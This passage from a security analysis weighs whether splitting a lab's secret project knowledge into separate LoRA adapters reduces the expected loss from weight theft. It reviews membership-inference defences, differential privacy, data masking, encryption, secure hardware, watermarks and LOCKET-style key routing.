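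At level 5, a thief needs a separate operation against each compartment, so his costs rise with the number of compartments. Even a recruited employee can reach only one compartment.

Project adapters fit this scheme better than a combined model. From level 2 upwards, the report's benchmarks require a lab to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to deploy the resulting model only within the same security boundary. A lab can keep each project's adapter within that project's boundary, which is impossible for a single model trained on ten projects with separate boundaries.

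Separate thefts also give the lab more chances to catch the thief. Suppose the lab has an independent 20% chance of noticing each theft. A thief would then have an 80% chance of taking one combined file unnoticed, but only an 11% chance of taking ten files unnoticed in ten separate thefts.

RAND's recommendation rests on expert judgment from a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 specialists. They strongly agreed that insights should be compartmented but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. The report doesn't measure how much compartments reduce losses. Its argument concerns people, documents and computer systems, so applying it to adapters is an inference.

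### What splitting makes easier for a thief

A project adapter is a convenient file to steal. A thief can copy it out of the network in minutes, and nearly everything it adds to the base model concerns one secret project. Because the lab has to label each adapter somehow so that servers can find it, a thief who wants one project's secrets can take just that project's adapter.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving compartments codewords that reveal nothing about their contents, and keeping the list that links codewords to subjects secret too. But an adapter system's retriever may reveal the same links. In AdapterSwap, the retriever picks an adapter according to the topic of the query. Fleshman and colleagues found that its first choice was right 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the base model, and that the right adapter was among its top three at least 93% of the time. The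 retriever processes queries with a public text-encoding model, so a thief who copied it could use it without the lab's base model. The thief could enter a question about ordering training data and see which adapter the retriever picked.

Splitting may also make each secret easier to recover. Fleshman and colleagues trained adapters on collections of about 10,600 to 85,600 pages and found that those trained on smaller collections tended to predict their documents better, probably because they had more weights per training token. The collections came from different websites, so some of the difference may reflect how predictable each site's text was. Splitting also helped in the phone-book experiment by Back and colleagues, where several small adapters learned a list that a single adapter with the same total number of weights could not. A combined adapter with too little room for all ten projects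 may be worth less than 100 to a thief, while ten separate ones reveal nearly everything.

Splitting also multiplies the copies the lab must track, because each adapter has its own backups and training checkpoints (versions saved during training). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list checkpoints among the poorly guarded copies that let thieves get around access controls.

RAND also advises labs to assemble sensitive material only when a job needs it and to remove the assembled version afterwards, so that few complete copies exist. This counts against adapters of any kind, because a trained adapter stays assembled until someone deletes it.

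### A worked example

A simple model shows how these arguments trade off. If store i has a probability p_i of theft in a year and holds secrets worth V_i, then

expected loss = Σ p_i V_i, added up over all the stores

*Investing in Cybersecurity*, which explains Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's well-known model of security spending, likewise measures expected loss as the probability of a breach times its cost.

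If the lab keeps all its secrets, worth 100, in one store with a 2% chance of theft, its expected loss is 2. If it instead splits them among ten adapters worth 10 each, each with an independent 2% chance of theft, the expected loss is still 2. The chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, but the lab loses only 10 per theft. The table shows what happens when the adapters are safer or less safe than the combined store.

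| Arrangement | Risk for each store or adapter | Expected loss | Chance of at least one theft | Largest loss from one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 2% | 2 | 2% | 100 |
| Ten adapters | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5% | 10 |
| Ten adapters | 2% | 2 | 18% | 10 |
| Ten adapters | 6% | 6 | 46% | 10 |

If the single store has risk p and each adapter has risk q, splitting changes the expected loss from 100p to 100q. Splitting therefore lowers the expected loss only if q is smaller than p, however many adapters there are. When some secrets are worth more than others, it lowers the expected loss only if the adapters' average risk, weighted by value, is smaller than p.

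At equal risk, a lab might still prefer to split its secrets. Splitting would replace a 2% chance of losing everything with an 18% chance of a smaller loss, and the lab might survive losing one project but not all ten.

Whether the risk of theft is lower for one adapter (q) than for the combined store (p) may depend mainly on who can copy the files. Suppose p is 2%, and all of it comes from 100 employees who can open the combined store, each adding about 0.02 percentage points. If only ten employees can copy each project's adapter, its risk falls to about 0.2%. But if another 90 people who run the servers can copy every adapter, each adapter's risk is back to 2%, even though those 90 have no clearance to use any of them.

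Splitting also makes security spending on each file harder to justify. Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad classes of breach risk, a firm should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. By that rule, the lab could justify up to 0.74 for the combined store, but only 0.074 for each of ten adapters at 2% risk. A control that costs 0.1 per file might be worthwhile for the combined store but not for an adapter. The model also assumes that a firm can reduce its risk but never eliminate it (University of Maryland, 2024).

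Most of the numbers in the example are assumptions:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Adapter and model sizes | Calculated from the dimensions of small open models |
| Theft risks of 0.5%, 2% and 6% | Assumed, with no public record of adapter thefts from which to estimate them |
| Total value of 100, split evenly | Assumed |
| Independent thefts | Assumed, and unlikely if the adapters share machines or staff |
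| A thief can use everything in the file | Assumed, although tests on small and mid-sized models recovered anything from almost nothing to almost everything |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the damage from losing any particular insight, so their report can't supply the missing values. The example is useful for comparing arrangements but not for predicting what a real lab would lose.

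### When one break-in takes every adapter

Operators often run adapters on shared machines to save money. *S-LoRA* (2023) presents a system that can serve thousands of adapters from one machine, and *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that ran 25 adapted versions of Mistral-7B on a single graphics processor. The website's software loads adapters from storage as requests arrive and can move them to ordinary memory or disk to free space. Someone who took control of such a machine could probably copy every adapter it had loaded or cached.

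To include this in the example, let c be the chance of a break-in that takes all ten adapters, and q the chance that a thief takes a particular adapter separately. Each adapter's total risk is then

c + (1 − c)q

If c is 1% and q is 0.5%, the expected loss is about 1.5, compared with 2 for the combined store, but the lab still has a 1% chance of losing everything. If c is 2%, as high as the risk to the combined store, the expected loss rises to about 2.5 because the lab has kept the original risk and added ten smaller ones.

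Sharing can be dangerous even when it leaves the expected loss unchanged. If each adapter's total risk is 2%, but every theft takes all ten, the expected loss is still 2. The lab then has a 2% chance of losing 100, the same as if it had never split the secrets.

RAND's two strictest levels are designed to prevent this sort of linked loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate encryption keys and few or no shared databases at level 4. At level 5, the most sensitive compartments also use different suppliers and share no staff.

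For adapters, complete separation would mean ten groups of servers, each with its own copy of the base model. A two-terabyte base would take 20 terabytes of serving memory. The lab would also have to guard nine more copies of the base, and would lose much of the saving that adapters bring. It might make sense to pay for a separate server for one or two exceptionally valuable projects and let the others share.

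### When one project is worth more than the rest

Suppose that project 7 is worth 55 and each of the others is worth 5. If every adapter has a 2% risk of theft, the expected loss is still 2, but a single theft can now cause a loss of 55, so splitting limits the worst loss much less.

On the other hand, the lab can concentrate its security on one file. If it cuts project 7's risk to 0.5% and leaves the others at 2%, the expected loss falls to about 1.2. With a combined store, it would have to apply the extra protection to everything, which would inconvenience all ten teams.

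A thief can concentrate his efforts too. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a thief steals exactly one adapter this year. If he takes one at random, the expected loss is 1.8, because the average adapter is worth 10. If he knows which one is project 7's, which is worth 55, and can steal it as easily as any other, the expected loss is 9.9. Clear labels could therefore raise the lab's expected loss a great deal when its secrets differ in value, but make little difference when they are all worth about the same.

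Codewords help only if the thief has to choose which adapter to steal. A thief with the base model could copy all ten small adapters and work out later which one he wanted.

The lab may find it hard to decide which file to protect most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. An unfinished project's value may also be unclear until its experiments succeed, and by then less well guarded copies of its adapter may be in several places.

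### When secrets are useful only together

Splitting helps most when one project's secrets are of little use without the others. Suppose that k stolen adapters are worth k² to a thief. One is then worth 1, five are worth 25, and all ten are worth 100. If each has an independent risk q, the expected loss is

10q + 90q²

This comes to 0.24 at 2% risk per adapter and 0.92 at 6%, compared with 2 for the combined store. Splitting would do worse than the combined store only if each adapter's risk exceeded about 10%.

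This result holds only if nobody collects all the pieces. *On Sharing Private Data with Multiple Non-Colluding Adversaries* (Rekatsinas, Deshpande and Machanavajjhala, 2013) sets out a theory of dividing sensitive data among several untrusted parties, on the assumption that they don't work together. A thief who takes ten adapters from one server can combine their secrets without anyone's help. If every theft took all ten, the expected loss at 2% risk would again be 2.

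The lab's own agents may also need several projects at once. *PermDoRA* (2026), like the work by Jayaraman and colleagues, merges adapters for roles that have access to several domains. A merged adapter for five projects is worth 25 to a thief under the k² rule, and 50 under the original assumption that every project is worth 10 on its own.

The lab could keep the adapters separate and combine them only while answering a query, but this can work badly. In tests by Fleshman and colleagues, averaging the retriever's two top-ranked adapters instead of using only the first raised perplexity from 1.9 to 34.8 on Mistral-7B, and from 3.1 to 588 on Gemma-7B. Each test document had been in only one adapter's training data, so the second adapter mostly interfered. Averaging might do less harm on questions that need information from two projects. This weakness doesn't protect against theft, because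 a thief with the base model can load the adapters one at a time and combine the answers himself.

### When several adapters contain the same secret

If several projects rely on the same secret, splitting can create more opportunities to steal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a lab has to share many techniques widely among the engineers and other staff who apply them. A better training method, for instance, might appear in the code and logs of every project.

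Suppose that one such method is worth 20, and the remaining 80 is split evenly among the projects. Each adapter then contains secrets worth 28, its own 8 plus the shared 20. With an independent risk of 2% for each adapter, there is an 18% chance that at least one theft exposes the shared method. The expected loss is

20 × 0.183 + 80 × 0.02 = 5.3

This is more than twice the combined store's expected loss, even though each adapter is exactly as hard to steal as that store. Splitting would lower the expected loss only if the lab got each adapter's risk below about 0.7%.

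The lab could try to remove the shared method from the project documents and train an eleventh adapter on it. If that adapter also had a 2% risk, the expected loss would return to 2. But agents on every project would need to load it alongside their own adapter, so more machines would hold it and its risk would probably be higher.

Removing the method completely would also be difficult. Its name might not appear in Project 4's logs, but the logs could include settings that make sense only to someone using it. In RAND's fictional lab, even the edited summary brings a little of ALPINE's knowledge into SUMMIT, and that knowledge could end up in SUMMIT's training data.

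*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is almost impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. This argument concerns dividing the weights inside one model. Adapters avoid that problem because the lab trains each one separately, but adapters for different projects still learn the same secret if it appears in each project's documents.

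### Does the adapter matter if a thief can take the documents?

All four arrangements leave the source documents stored somewhere, and those documents are usually worth more to a thief than an adapter trained on them. They contain exact code and settings, and a thief can read them without needing a base model or risking invented answers. Someone who has broken into project 7's document store has little reason to take the adapter as well. For most labs, it is therefore useful to estimate how much risk the adapter adds to the risk they already have.

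Let s be the chance that a thief takes a project's documents, and q the chance that he takes its adapter. If the documents are worth V, and the adapter gives him a fraction f of that value, then for independent thefts

added expected loss = (1 − s) × q × f × V

If a project is worth 10 and its documents have a 2% risk of theft, the expected loss from the documents alone is 0.2. An adapter that has the same risk and conveys half the documents' value adds about 0.1 to the expected loss. It adds nothing if the lab keeps it beside the documents and any thief who can reach one can reach both.

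The fraction f is the best-measured part of this formula, though the measurements are rough. Swadha and colleagues ran adapters on an 8-billion-weight model and recovered between 1% and 92% of the source documents' key instructions, depending on how they had trained the adapters. The share of a secret's value recovered can differ from the share of its instructions recovered, since one unusual setting may account for most of the value. There are no comparable measurements for s or q.

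An adapter adds more risk than a second copy of the documents in the same locked folder would if the adapter is also stored in places where the documents aren't. A server that answers project 7's queries needs the adapter but not the experiment logs, so the people who run it gain access to something they couldn't reach before. Software that scans outgoing files for sensitive text also wouldn't find any readable text in an adapter.

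The adapter may also help a thief who couldn't make good use of the documents. An outsider might need months to understand thousands of logs, but the adapted model could help him plan a training run on the first day. For him, f could then be greater than 1, even if the adapter had lost many of the details.

An adapter could reduce the total risk if it allowed the lab to lock the documents away. If this cut the documents' risk of theft from 2% to 0.5%, while the adapter had a 2% risk and conveyed half their value, the project's expected loss would fall from 2% to about 1.5% of the documents' value. The expected loss would fall as long as the adapter conveyed less than about three quarters of that value. But engineers still need to run the code and check the logs, so few active projects could lock away everything.

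Letting agents fetch documents avoids creating an adapter, but the documents then have to be available to the systems the agents use. If this raised the documents' risk of theft from 2% to 3%, the expected loss would be 0.3, about the same as for documents at 2% plus the adapter that conveys half their value. The formula leaves out one advantage of fetching. An intruder using someone else's account has to request documents a few at a time, and the lab can log and limit those requests, whereas someone who copies an adapter gets everything in it at once.

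## Which protections reduce the loss if an adapter is stolen?

Encryption can make a stolen adapter useless to a thief who lacks the key. If the thief gets readable weights and the base model, the lab's only protection is what its training kept out of the adapter. Some training methods make it much harder to tell which records the lab used, but none reliably hides an idea that runs through a whole project, because the lab trains the adapter to supply that idea to its agents.

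In the formula for the loss an adapter adds, egress limits, approval rules and encryption lower q, the chance that a thief gets a usable copy. Changes to the training method or the training data lower f, the fraction of the documents' value that the thief gets from the copy. Cleared agents use the same stored knowledge, so lowering f usually makes the adapter less useful to them too.

### Training the adapter to remember less

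Ran and colleagues tested four defences on adapters for Llama-2-7B, using the three datasets from their membership inference attacks. Dropout switches off a random share of the adapter's units at each training step, so the adapter can't fit any one record as closely. Weight decay penalises large weights. Differential privacy limits each record's influence and adds noise. The fourth defence leaves out the matrices that seem to leak most.

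The table gives the AUC of the most successful attack, with the model's loss on unseen text in brackets. A good defence lowers the AUC towards 0.5 without raising the loss.

| Training | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.764 (1.099) | 0.724 (1.043) | 0.779 (0.952) |
| 85% dropout | 0.686 (1.096) | 0.663 (1.042) | 0.736 (0.955) |
| 95% dropout | 0.610 (1.098) | 0.611 (1.043) | 0.691 (0.959) |
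| 99% dropout | 0.553 (1.108) | 0.543 (1.050) | 0.602 (0.970) |
| Strongest weight decay | 0.766 (1.098) | 0.721 (1.043) | 0.777 (0.953) |
| Differential privacy, weak (ε = 10) | 0.539 (1.223) | 0.525 (1.080) | 0.527 (1.090) |
| Differential privacy, strong (ε = 0.1) | 0.531 (1.969) | 0.510 (1.255) | 0.516 (1.473) |

Weight decay did not protect against the attacks. Differential privacy made them barely more successful than guessing, but it also made the models worse at predicting unseen text and multiplied training time by 7 to 31. Dropout protected against the attacks with little apparent downside, but only at rates far above the 5% that Ran and colleagues used by default.

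Leaving some layers unadapted worked about as well as 95% dropout. In Llama-2, the MLP part of each layer has "up" and "gate" matrices, which expand a token's internal representation, and a "down" matrix, which shrinks it. Leaving the up and gate matrices unadapted, while raising the rank to keep the adapter's size similar, lowered the best AUC to 0.620 on news, 0.628 on conversations and 0.654 on medical questions. The model became moderately worse on the medical questions and hardly changed on the other two datasets. This result fits the finding that MLP adapters store more per weight than attention adapters.

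Training on a base model compressed to four bits per weight gave a smaller gain. It lowered the best AUC by 0.024 to 0.030 and slightly raised the loss.

Loss on unseen text may understate the harm dropout does to a compartment adapter. It shows whether the adapter has learned the general subject, but agents on project 7 also need to know what happened in particular experiments. On the news data, 95% dropout left the loss on unseen text unchanged but raised the loss on the training records from about 1.04 to 1.08, so the adapter retained less about those records. A hospital would welcome that, but a research lab might find that its agents could no longer recall useful results.

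Ran and colleagues tested these defences only against membership inference. A thief who asks the adapted model to explain the project's method might learn just as much from one trained with 95% dropout. For a secret that agents need to apply but never recite, reinforcement learning may be better, since it stored none of the planted codes in the experiments by Tan and colleagues.

### What differential privacy guarantees

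Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. A lab usually applies it by changing each training step:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch. The gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that record.
2. Clip each gradient, meaning shrink it to a fixed maximum length C if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise scaled to C, and divide by the number of records.
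4. Update the adapter's weights with the result.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. The guarantee is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the lab would have been almost as likely to get the same adapter had it trained without the record. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where this guarantee fails.

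At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most about 2.7% of the training records. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the formula places no useful limit on such a test, and experiments are needed to tell whether training at that level protects the records.

This guarantee still applies after a theft. It covers anything the thief does with the weights, including attacks nobody has invented yet, even if the thief already knows every other record.

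Differential privacy protects one record at a time. If 50 experiment logs describe the same training recipe and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for all 50 together is only ε = 50, which is effectively no protection. Differential privacy may therefore protect a password that appears in one file without protecting the recipe that made the project valuable.

Google DeepMind trained *VaultGemma*, a language model with a billion weights, from scratch with a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 for each training sequence. In its technical report, Google found no detectable memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's test fits the guarantee for single records but probably misses the sequences the model is most likely to have memorized. For their own evaluation, they chose passages found at least five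 times in the Pile, a large public text collection, according to *dp sgd memorization*, a blog post about the evaluation.

Differential privacy lets a model learn what many records have in common while hiding what is peculiar to each. That suits a hospital that wants to learn about a disease without exposing any patient, but in a research project the secret is often what the records have in common. A lab could treat everything that mentions the recipe as a single record. The guarantee would then cover the recipe, but the agents would hardly learn it.

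### How well it works against stronger attacks

Marek and colleagues also tried their shadow-model attack on models trained with differential privacy. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B on familiar data (from the same sources as its pretraining text) and unfamiliar data (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia). They used LoRA, full fine-tuning, training only the last layer, and prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model treats as earlier context. The table gives the average AUC.

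| Method | Familiar data, ε = 8 | Familiar data, ε = 0.1 | Unfamiliar data, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Familiar data leaked somewhat more on average. Book text that the base model had seen in pretraining leaked no more than unseen text from the same collection, so resemblance to the pretraining data seems to matter more than overlap with it. A lab's private code and research notes probably resemble the code and papers in its base model's pretraining data, which would put them among the data more likely to leak.

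Marek and colleagues conclude that LoRA protects unfamiliar data best, but its lead there is narrow, since prefix tuning did equally well at ε = 8. LoRA's clearest advantage in the table is on familiar data at ε = 0.1. LoRA also gave better privacy for the same quality of prediction. On GitHub code, private LoRA and private full fine-tuning both reached a perplexity of 4.8, but the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning.

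Small differences between these figures mean little. If the training records are chosen at random, an ε of 0.1 should keep the average AUC below about 0.55. Several figures in the table are higher, so the test method probably accounts for some of the apparent leakage.

When the attacker had only the base model for comparison, the attack's average AUC against LoRA at ε = 8 was 0.51 on unfamiliar data and 0.52 on familiar data. Ran and colleagues also got results close to guessing at ε = 10. An outsider who steals a differentially private adapter would therefore learn little about which documents the lab used, but an insider with other records from the project might learn more.

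Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 to protect against the stronger attacker. In tests by Ran and colleagues, even ε = 0.1 raised the loss on medical questions from 0.95 to 1.47. The noise can also make training less stable, as Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge in Google's announcement of VaultGemma.

### Is LoRA private by design?

Some researchers argue that LoRA already provides differential privacy without added noise. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024), in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, study a version that fills the A matrix with random numbers, freezes it, and trains only B. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use, this version in effect uses

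G AᵀA = G + G(AᵀA − I)

where I is the identity matrix. The last term behaves like random noise, and it grows as the rank falls. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi prove a privacy guarantee on several conditions:

- A has random Gaussian entries and never changes, whereas ordinary LoRA trains A as well.
- No record's gradient exceeds a fixed size.
- The gradients added up over training change the matrix by at least a minimum amount in every output direction (a lower bound on an eigenvalue).
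- The lab releases only the final model.

The guarantee also weakens very quickly as the number of training steps grows.

Their own experiments give mixed support. They attacked GPT-2 models with 125 million weights, comparing each with a reference model trained on similar data. On Enron emails, the attack's AUC fell from 0.876 with full fine-tuning to 0.757 with ordinary LoRA and 0.614 with A frozen. On the Penn Treebank, the attack on the frozen version still correctly identified 55.6% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate. A guarantee consistent with that result would need an ε of at least 4. The frozen version also predicted unseen text less well on every dataset, so some of its privacy may have come from learning less.

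*LoRA and Privacy* (Hu, Düngler et al., 2026) proves that LoRA without added noise is not differentially private for any ε. Changing one record changes the gradient matrix, and a random projection almost never hides that change completely. The paper confirms this on image classifiers, using an attacker who knew every training record except one and could choose an unusual record to test. The attack's AUC was above 0.99 at every rank from 16 to 512.

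Few real thieves would know that much, and Hu and colleagues accept that LoRA can make weaker attacks less successful. But theft further weakens the claim of built-in privacy, because the argument treats A as a source of random noise and the thief can read A in the stolen file.

LoRA can still make deliberate noise more effective. Hu and colleagues show that a random projection of rank r keeps about r/d of a given change to a matrix of width d. At rank 16 and width 4,096, that is 0.4%, so the lab needs less noise to hide what remains. In their image experiments, this approach was more accurate than ordinary private training when ε was small, but not at larger values. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) conjectures that low rank limits each record's influence.

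### Changing what goes into the training data

The simplest data measure is to remove names, keys and exact values before training, because a thief can't extract a password that the lab never put into the training data.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained one adapter for Llama-3.2-1B on European court cases and another on the same cases after software had masked personal details. An attacker who tried to pick the right name for a blank from 50 candidates succeeded 29% of the time with the first adapter and 12% with the second, compared with 2% for guessing. Masking also reduced the share of personal details that the model reproduced in free writing from 4.0% to 0.2%.

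Masking did much less to hide which cases were in the training data. In a loss-based membership test, the AUC fell only from 0.689 to 0.628, because the adapter had still learned the rest of each document. Training an adapter with differential privacy at ε = 8 lowered the AUC to 0.503.

Software can find names and dates because they have recognisable forms, but it would have more trouble with a sentence explaining why project 7 trains on easy examples last. Someone who understands the project would have to review such passages, and removing them could leave the agents without knowledge they need. Even a careful reviewer may miss a rule that the model can infer from examples, as happened with the linear formula in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

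The lab can also reduce repetition by deleting duplicate files and making fewer passes through the data. Bossy and colleagues found that repetition greatly increased exact recall of medical records at rank 64. Deleting accidental copies, such as the same configuration file in 200 experiment folders, has little downside, but it won't remove an important idea that is reworded throughout the project. A strict limit on repetition could also make the agents less capable, because Back and colleagues found that adapters learned more about machine-learning papers when the material was reworded in several ways.

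Mixing ordinary text into the training data mainly makes it harder for a thief to learn the project's subject by comparing the adapted model with its base. This worked well in some of Minder and colleagues' tests but less well against Kocher and colleagues' later method. The lab has to pay for training on the extra text, and the adapter may learn the project less thoroughly.

A more selective approach is to train the adapter on general working knowledge and keep exact facts in access-controlled documents. Project 7's adapter might learn how to diagnose a failed run, while the agent looks up the batch size and the order of the training stages in those documents. Someone who stole the adapter would then get some of the diagnostic skill but not these settings.

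This approach makes agents depend on a search that may miss the right page, and it requires the documents to be available to the systems the agents use. It also works only if the lab can separate the skill from the secret. An adapter that has learned to use an unpublished technique, for example, may be able to explain it.

### Encryption, secure hardware and ownership marks

With encryption at rest, the lab stores the adapter in scrambled form and keeps the key elsewhere. Someone who copies the file from a disk, registry or backup can't use it without the key. If each project has its own key, a thief who steals one key can't open all ten adapters.

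Encryption also helps with old backups, which may hold an adapter trained on documents that the lab has since deleted. The lab can destroy the key to that version, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies already stolen. This fails if the thief also took the key or has already decrypted the file.

A server can't answer queries with encrypted weights, so it has to decrypt the adapter in memory, where anyone who controls the server may be able to copy it. Some processors and AI chips can run software in a protected area that the machine's own operators can't read. A key server can withhold the adapter's decryption key until the hardware proves that it is running approved software.

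Secure hardware could prevent the people who run the servers from reading the adapter. In the earlier example, where ten people had clearance for a project and another 90 ran the servers, the 90 would then add much less to the risk of theft. The lab would need suitable machines, would find faults harder to investigate, and would have to trust the hardware, in which researchers have repeatedly found flaws. An intruder with a cleared account could still query the adapter.

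An ownership mark is a hidden pattern in an adapter's weights or behaviour that lets the lab recognise a copy. If each copy carries a different mark, the lab may be able to tell which one leaked, and the risk of discovery could deter an insider. But a mark doesn't stop anyone from running the file or reading its secrets. To detect the mark, the lab also has to find and test the thief's model, which it may never be able to do if the thief uses it privately. If the thief writes down a secret, such as a recipe, the written copy won't carry the mark.

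A thief can erase a mark in a LoRA adapter's separate A and B matrices by replacing them with another pair that has the same product, which leaves the adapter's behavior unchanged. A durable mark therefore has to be in the product or in the model's answers, though further training might weaken even those marks.

### Why a key that controls answers doesn't protect the file

LOCKET uses a secret key, a token at the start of the prompt, to select the adapter. A small network makes the selection from the base model's internal state at that token. Only the right key should select the revealing adapter, which was trained on the original text.

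When each of the model's 128,259 vocabulary tokens was tried in the key's position, the gate selected the revealing adapter only for the real key. Later text in the prompt can't change the choice, because the model computes its state at the key's position before it processes that text.

LOCKET does not protect a stolen copy of the revealing adapter, because its key selects the adapter but does not encrypt it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy write that LOCKET "controls which adapter answers a request but not what that adapter has learned".

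Their results with the correct key give some idea of what such a thief could do. Given 50 candidate names from the court cases, the attacker picked the right one between 23% and 66% of the time, depending on the base model. A thief would also have the weights, so he could try attacks that these tests didn't include. For LOCKET's key to protect the file as well, a lab would have to encrypt the revealing adapter and keep the decryption key from the thief.

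The table compares the measures by the loss each one reduces.

| Measure | Loss it reduces | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% dropout | Membership inference | Best AUC fell by 0.09 to 0.15 on Llama-2-7B | Little on unseen text, but weaker memory of training records |
| Leaving out up and gate matrices | Membership inference | Similar reduction on the same model | Moderately worse on medical questions |
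| Weight decay | None found | No effect on the same model | Little |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference and recovery of single records | Near guessing against weaker attacks, but some leakage at ε = 8 with a shadow model | Worse predictions, 7 to 31 times the training time, and little protection for repeated secrets |
| LoRA's own randomness | Some membership inference | Lower AUC than full fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues disprove any general guarantee | No extra cost, but a thief can read A |
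| Removing names and exact values | Recovery of those details | Correct guesses of names fell from 29% to 12% | Review work, and agents lose the details too |
| Avoiding repetition | Word-for-word recovery | Less exact recall in medical-record tests at rank 64 | Agents may learn important ideas less well |
| Mixing in ordinary text | Discovery of the subject | Mixed results on models trained on false facts | Extra training, and possibly weaker learning |
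| Exact facts in controlled documents | Loss of settings, keys and figures | Inferred, since the adapter never sees them | Searches can fail, and the documents need protection |
| Encryption at rest | Use of copied files and backups | Inferred from how encryption works | Key management, and no protection in serving memory |
| Secure hardware | Copying by people who run the servers | Inferred from its design | Special machines, possible flaws, and no protection against queries |
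| Ownership marks | None directly, but may identify a leaked copy | Inferred from how marks work | A thief may remove them or never expose his copy |
| LOCKET's key | Leakage through unauthorised queries | Correct routing in all reported tests | No protection once a thief has the revealing adapter |
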